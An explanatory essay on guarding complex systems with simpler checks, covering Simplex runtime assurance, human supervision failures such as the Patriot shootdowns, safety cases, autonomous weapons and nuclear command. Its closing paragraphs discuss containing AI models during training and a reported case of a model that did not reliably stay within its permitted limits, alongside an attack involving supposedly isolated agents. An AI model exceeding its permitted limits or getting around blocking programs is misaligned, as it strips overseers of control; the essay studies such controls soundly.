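An engineer who cannot verify a complex program may still be able to verify a simple one that limits the harm the complex one can do. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, called this "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs, a slow one that we can prove correct and a fast one that we can't. We let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then check in a single pass that they are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts them, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

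A steering command is harder to check, since it may be impossible to tell in time whether it is the best one. Sha's Simplex architecture makes an easier check, which is whether the simple controller could still recover if the machine carried out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

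Spare copies of a controller share its design faults, but a simple backup probably shares few of them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety, so it can be much less capable than the learned controller. Sha adds that the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup or the switch between the two, that the backup must get to run in time, and that it must work despite whatever faults the designers have assumed. A kernel such as seL4 can help meet the first of these conditions.

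The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, Auto GCAS, that supervises the pilot. It constantly monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), flying into the ground is the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, who can lose consciousness in hard turns. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, 2021) describes one rescue in which the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since 2014.

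Cars are harder because the simple controller also has to notice obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design in which a conventional program checks for obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The program is mathematically guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if it is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. The table uses made-up but plausible values, with braking at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres.

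| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Smallest obstacle the car is sure to detect in time |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 13 m | 23 cm |
| 72 km/h | 43 m | 53 cm |
| 108 km/h | 90 m | 1 m |

A child lying on a motorway could fall below the last figure. The guarantee also covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and the earlier design can respond to one only by stopping the car completely. It may stop unnecessarily, even when the learned software is working properly. Bansal and colleagues reduce these unnecessary stops by having the safety program first report the violated limit to the learned software and request another plan. The safety program also uses lane markings from the learned software. Safety standards normally forbid a safety program to rely on unverified information, so the study derives conditions under which using these markings leaves the guarantee intact.

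Neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its normal procedure and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Designers can also limit where and when a machine operates. In 2020 the United Nations adopted a regulation that allowed automated lane-keeping only at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour. Such rules keep machines out of many untested situations, but conditions can still change inside the permitted area, as they did for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco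 blackout.

### Putting a person in charge

When designers can't automate a task safely, they often have a person watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this gives the operator a job that people do badly. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks that they could not work out how to automate.

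Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a screen on which very little happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. An alarm can alert them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Skills also fade without practice, and an operator who has not been controlling the process does not know its recent history when it suddenly needs attention. If a computer decides faster than a person, using more information, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

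Human supervision can become less reliable as the machine improves. Suppose a supervisor approves 100 decisions a day. If the machine is wrong once in 100 decisions, the supervisor sees about one error a day and stays alert. If it is wrong once in 10,000, the supervisor sees an error about every 100 days, and in between learns that approval is always right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

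On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later another battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at it and destroyed its radar. Several days after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed the pilot. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, a Defense Science Board task force found that the software that distinguished friendly aircraft from enemies performed poorly, and that the crews had little other information about what was in the sky. Operation was "largely automatic", and "operators were trained to trust the software".

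British investigators found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The system's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They were formally in control of the system but had no independent evidence with which to challenge its classification.

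The number of friendly aircraft also made mistakes more likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes on average. According to the Army, the improved Patriots stopped all nine missiles headed for places they were defending. A system that is excellent against missiles can still be a serious danger to its own side when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles.

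People supervise a machine better when they have information that it lacks. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar detected nothing. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. He probably differed from the Patriot crews less in character than in information, time and training, all of which a designer can influence. Where a designer can provide none of these, Rosenberg's point about forced trust applies to the supervisor as much as to any other user.

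### Arguing that a system is safe

Proofs, restrictions and supervisors each give only partial grounds for trust, so somebody has to combine the evidence. A safety case does this as a structured argument. It starts with a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe on these roads in daylight" and divides it into smaller claims that together would make it true, for instance that the car detects pedestrians in time and that a failed sensor cannot disable the brakes. Each smaller claim needs support from either further claims or evidence, such as test results.

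Aviation relies more on prescribed development and testing steps. DO-178C, the standard for civil aircraft software since 2011, sorts programs into five levels by the harm a failure could do. Level A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and Level D, for minor effects, has 26. Developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and at Level A they must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 well-chosen tests can satisfy this rule.

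The standard sets no failure rate, and its evidence concerns whether the program meets its requirements, which can themselves be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software behaved largely as its requirements described, but they let it act on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both crashes.

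Learned components fit DO-178C poorly because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a network. According to *GURU* (2026), SAE International and the European body EUROCAE were still developing a standard for such components. Until it exists, airliner makers can use Sha's pattern. In his example, a guidance system certified only to Level C sends commands to an autopilot certified to Level A, and the autopilot protects the aircraft from bad ones.

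UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles. It lists many hazards and situations that the company must consider, calls for independent assessment, and requires the company to keep measuring, while the product is in service, whether the claims in its safety case are still true.

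The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that people given this task tend to find such evidence, and that they get better results if they try to show how the system could cause harm. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, is an example. In September 2006, not long after it was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They had left about 40 percent of the identified hazards open and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe.

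Overconfidence in the argument also distorts the conclusions drawn from later testing. An assessor who is 90 percent sure of a self-driving car's safety beforehand needs 76 million miles without a death to reach 95 percent. If an unbiased reading of the safety case would have justified only 50 percent, the assessor should be only 68 percent sure after the same miles. Lists like those in UL 4600 reduce the risk that authors forget a hazard, and independent assessors may be less attached to the conclusion. But a company usually pays its assessors, and they see mainly the evidence that the company chose to collect.

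### Weapons that choose their own targets

All four of these grounds are harder to rely on for autonomous weapons. An enemy will try to create conditions that the designers did not foresee, so proofs and tests may not apply. A weapon that has lost its radio link also has no supervisor.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, accepted that such weapons might make fewer mistakes than people on average. He was concerned about how much damage a failing weapon could do before somebody stopped it. If a person authorises each shot, a mistake leads to one wrong attack, and the person can then see the result and cease fire. An autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same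 software could do so at the same time. Scharre drew on Perrow's theory of accidents and treated the Patriot shootdowns as a warning.

Suppose that soldiers make 1,000 attacks in a battle and that each has an independent 2 percent chance of going wrong. About 20 will go wrong, and nearly always between 11 and 29. Now suppose that autonomous weapons also make 1,000 attacks per battle, and that none go wrong in 99 battles out of 100, but in the remaining battle an unforeseen condition makes them all go wrong. The weapons average ten wrong attacks per battle, half as many as the soldiers. A commander could still reasonably prefer the soldiers, since so many mistaken attacks at once could destroy an allied unit or start a war.

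Defenders of autonomous machines usually reply that people also make terrible mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot need not fire first to protect itself and does not act from fear or revenge. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. People can also misread correct information from machines. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew believed that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing.

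Arkin's argument is about the average number of mistakes and Scharre's is about the worst case, so both can be right. Arkin's argument also depends on weapons being able to distinguish civilians from fighters, which is much harder than recognising a ship or a radar. Scharre's argument is weaker for weapons that carry few rounds, operate briefly and stay in a small area, because those limits cap the damage whatever the software does.

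US policy depends largely on such limits. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The military must test the weapons under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, which was roughly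 the job of the Patriot batteries in 2003.

The word "appropriate" leaves much to those officials' judgment. The directive can probably stop an untested weapon, but it is less clear that it would stop one that has done well in tests and will not face a clever enemy until it is used in war.

### Nuclear command

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that nuclear command and control systems should not use technology that engineers cannot assure. These systems are the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order the use of weapons. She would prohibit AI in them and use hardware instead of software wherever hardware gives more assurance.

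She attributes the absence of accidental nuclear explosions mainly to very conservative engineering. Designers isolated the detonation system from stray energy, made it respond only to signals that could not arise by accident, and made sure that a fire or crash would disable it. They relied on simple mechanical devices and used no software. Several crashes of aircraft carrying nuclear weapons tested these measures, and none led to a nuclear explosion.

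Nancy Leveson distrusts more complex designs mainly because accidents can happen even when no part fails. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still falling. The legs and the software both met their requirements. In another case, a Navy pilot following a test plan aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, but the software substituted a live one because an antenna blocked the dummy's path.

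Leveson's method of analysis, STPA, looks for such combinations by asking how each command could be unsafe and what could cause a person or machine to give it. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency applied it to its new missile-defence system, shortly before deployment. In one scenario, a computer was meant to let launchers fire only if an operator had given permission and the system was tracking at least one active target. Operators could choose which rules removed old targets from the active list. If they switched off every rule, old targets stayed active for ever, and an accidental permission could then enable a launch when there was no real target, even though every component had worked as designed.

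Sagan's archives give reason to doubt that conservative engineering deserves so much credit, since people caught some of the false alarms by luck or good judgement. But this supports Leveson's conclusion more than the opposite one. If luck helped, the real margin was thinner than it looked, and adding components whose behaviour nobody can assure would thin it further. A more serious problem is that Leveson herself thinks it will not be possible to keep software out of critical functions in future. She therefore wants better methods of analysis, which can help with conventional software, and a ban on AI, for which she thinks they are not enough.

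Governments have so far accepted a narrower rule. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule would allow AI to analyse satellite images or rank possible threats for the people who decide. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning from such a system would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew, which had one minute.

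### What regulators and developers are doing

Car regulators are combining these grounds. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general, not only lane-keeping, and the UN forum that adopts vehicle rules was due to vote on it that June. Under the draft, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, present a safety case, submit the cars to tests, and report on how they perform in service. Continued approval would depend partly on that performance, because testing before sale cannot establish on its own that a car is safe.

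AI developers have started to borrow the same tool. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. A case for a finished product can cite the product's behaviour, but nobody can test a model before the training run that creates it. The argument would have to rest mostly on containment, meaning which systems the model can reach during training, who is watching, and how quickly they can stop it. The attack on Hugging Face in July is a good reason to require such an argument before release is considered, and to have outsiders check it, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated.

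Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was permitted to do. These limits differ from those in Sha's design. If a model is only instructed to stay within its limits, they hold as long as it follows the instructions. A separate program that blocks forbidden actions works whatever the model does, but someone has to specify those actions beforehand and make sure that the model cannot get around the program. That is feasible for a list of permitted websites but much harder for an instruction such as "tidy up my files but don't delete anything important". After a public release, customers would have connected the model to their own files, accounts and tools, and OpenAI could not have checked the limits on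 each of them.
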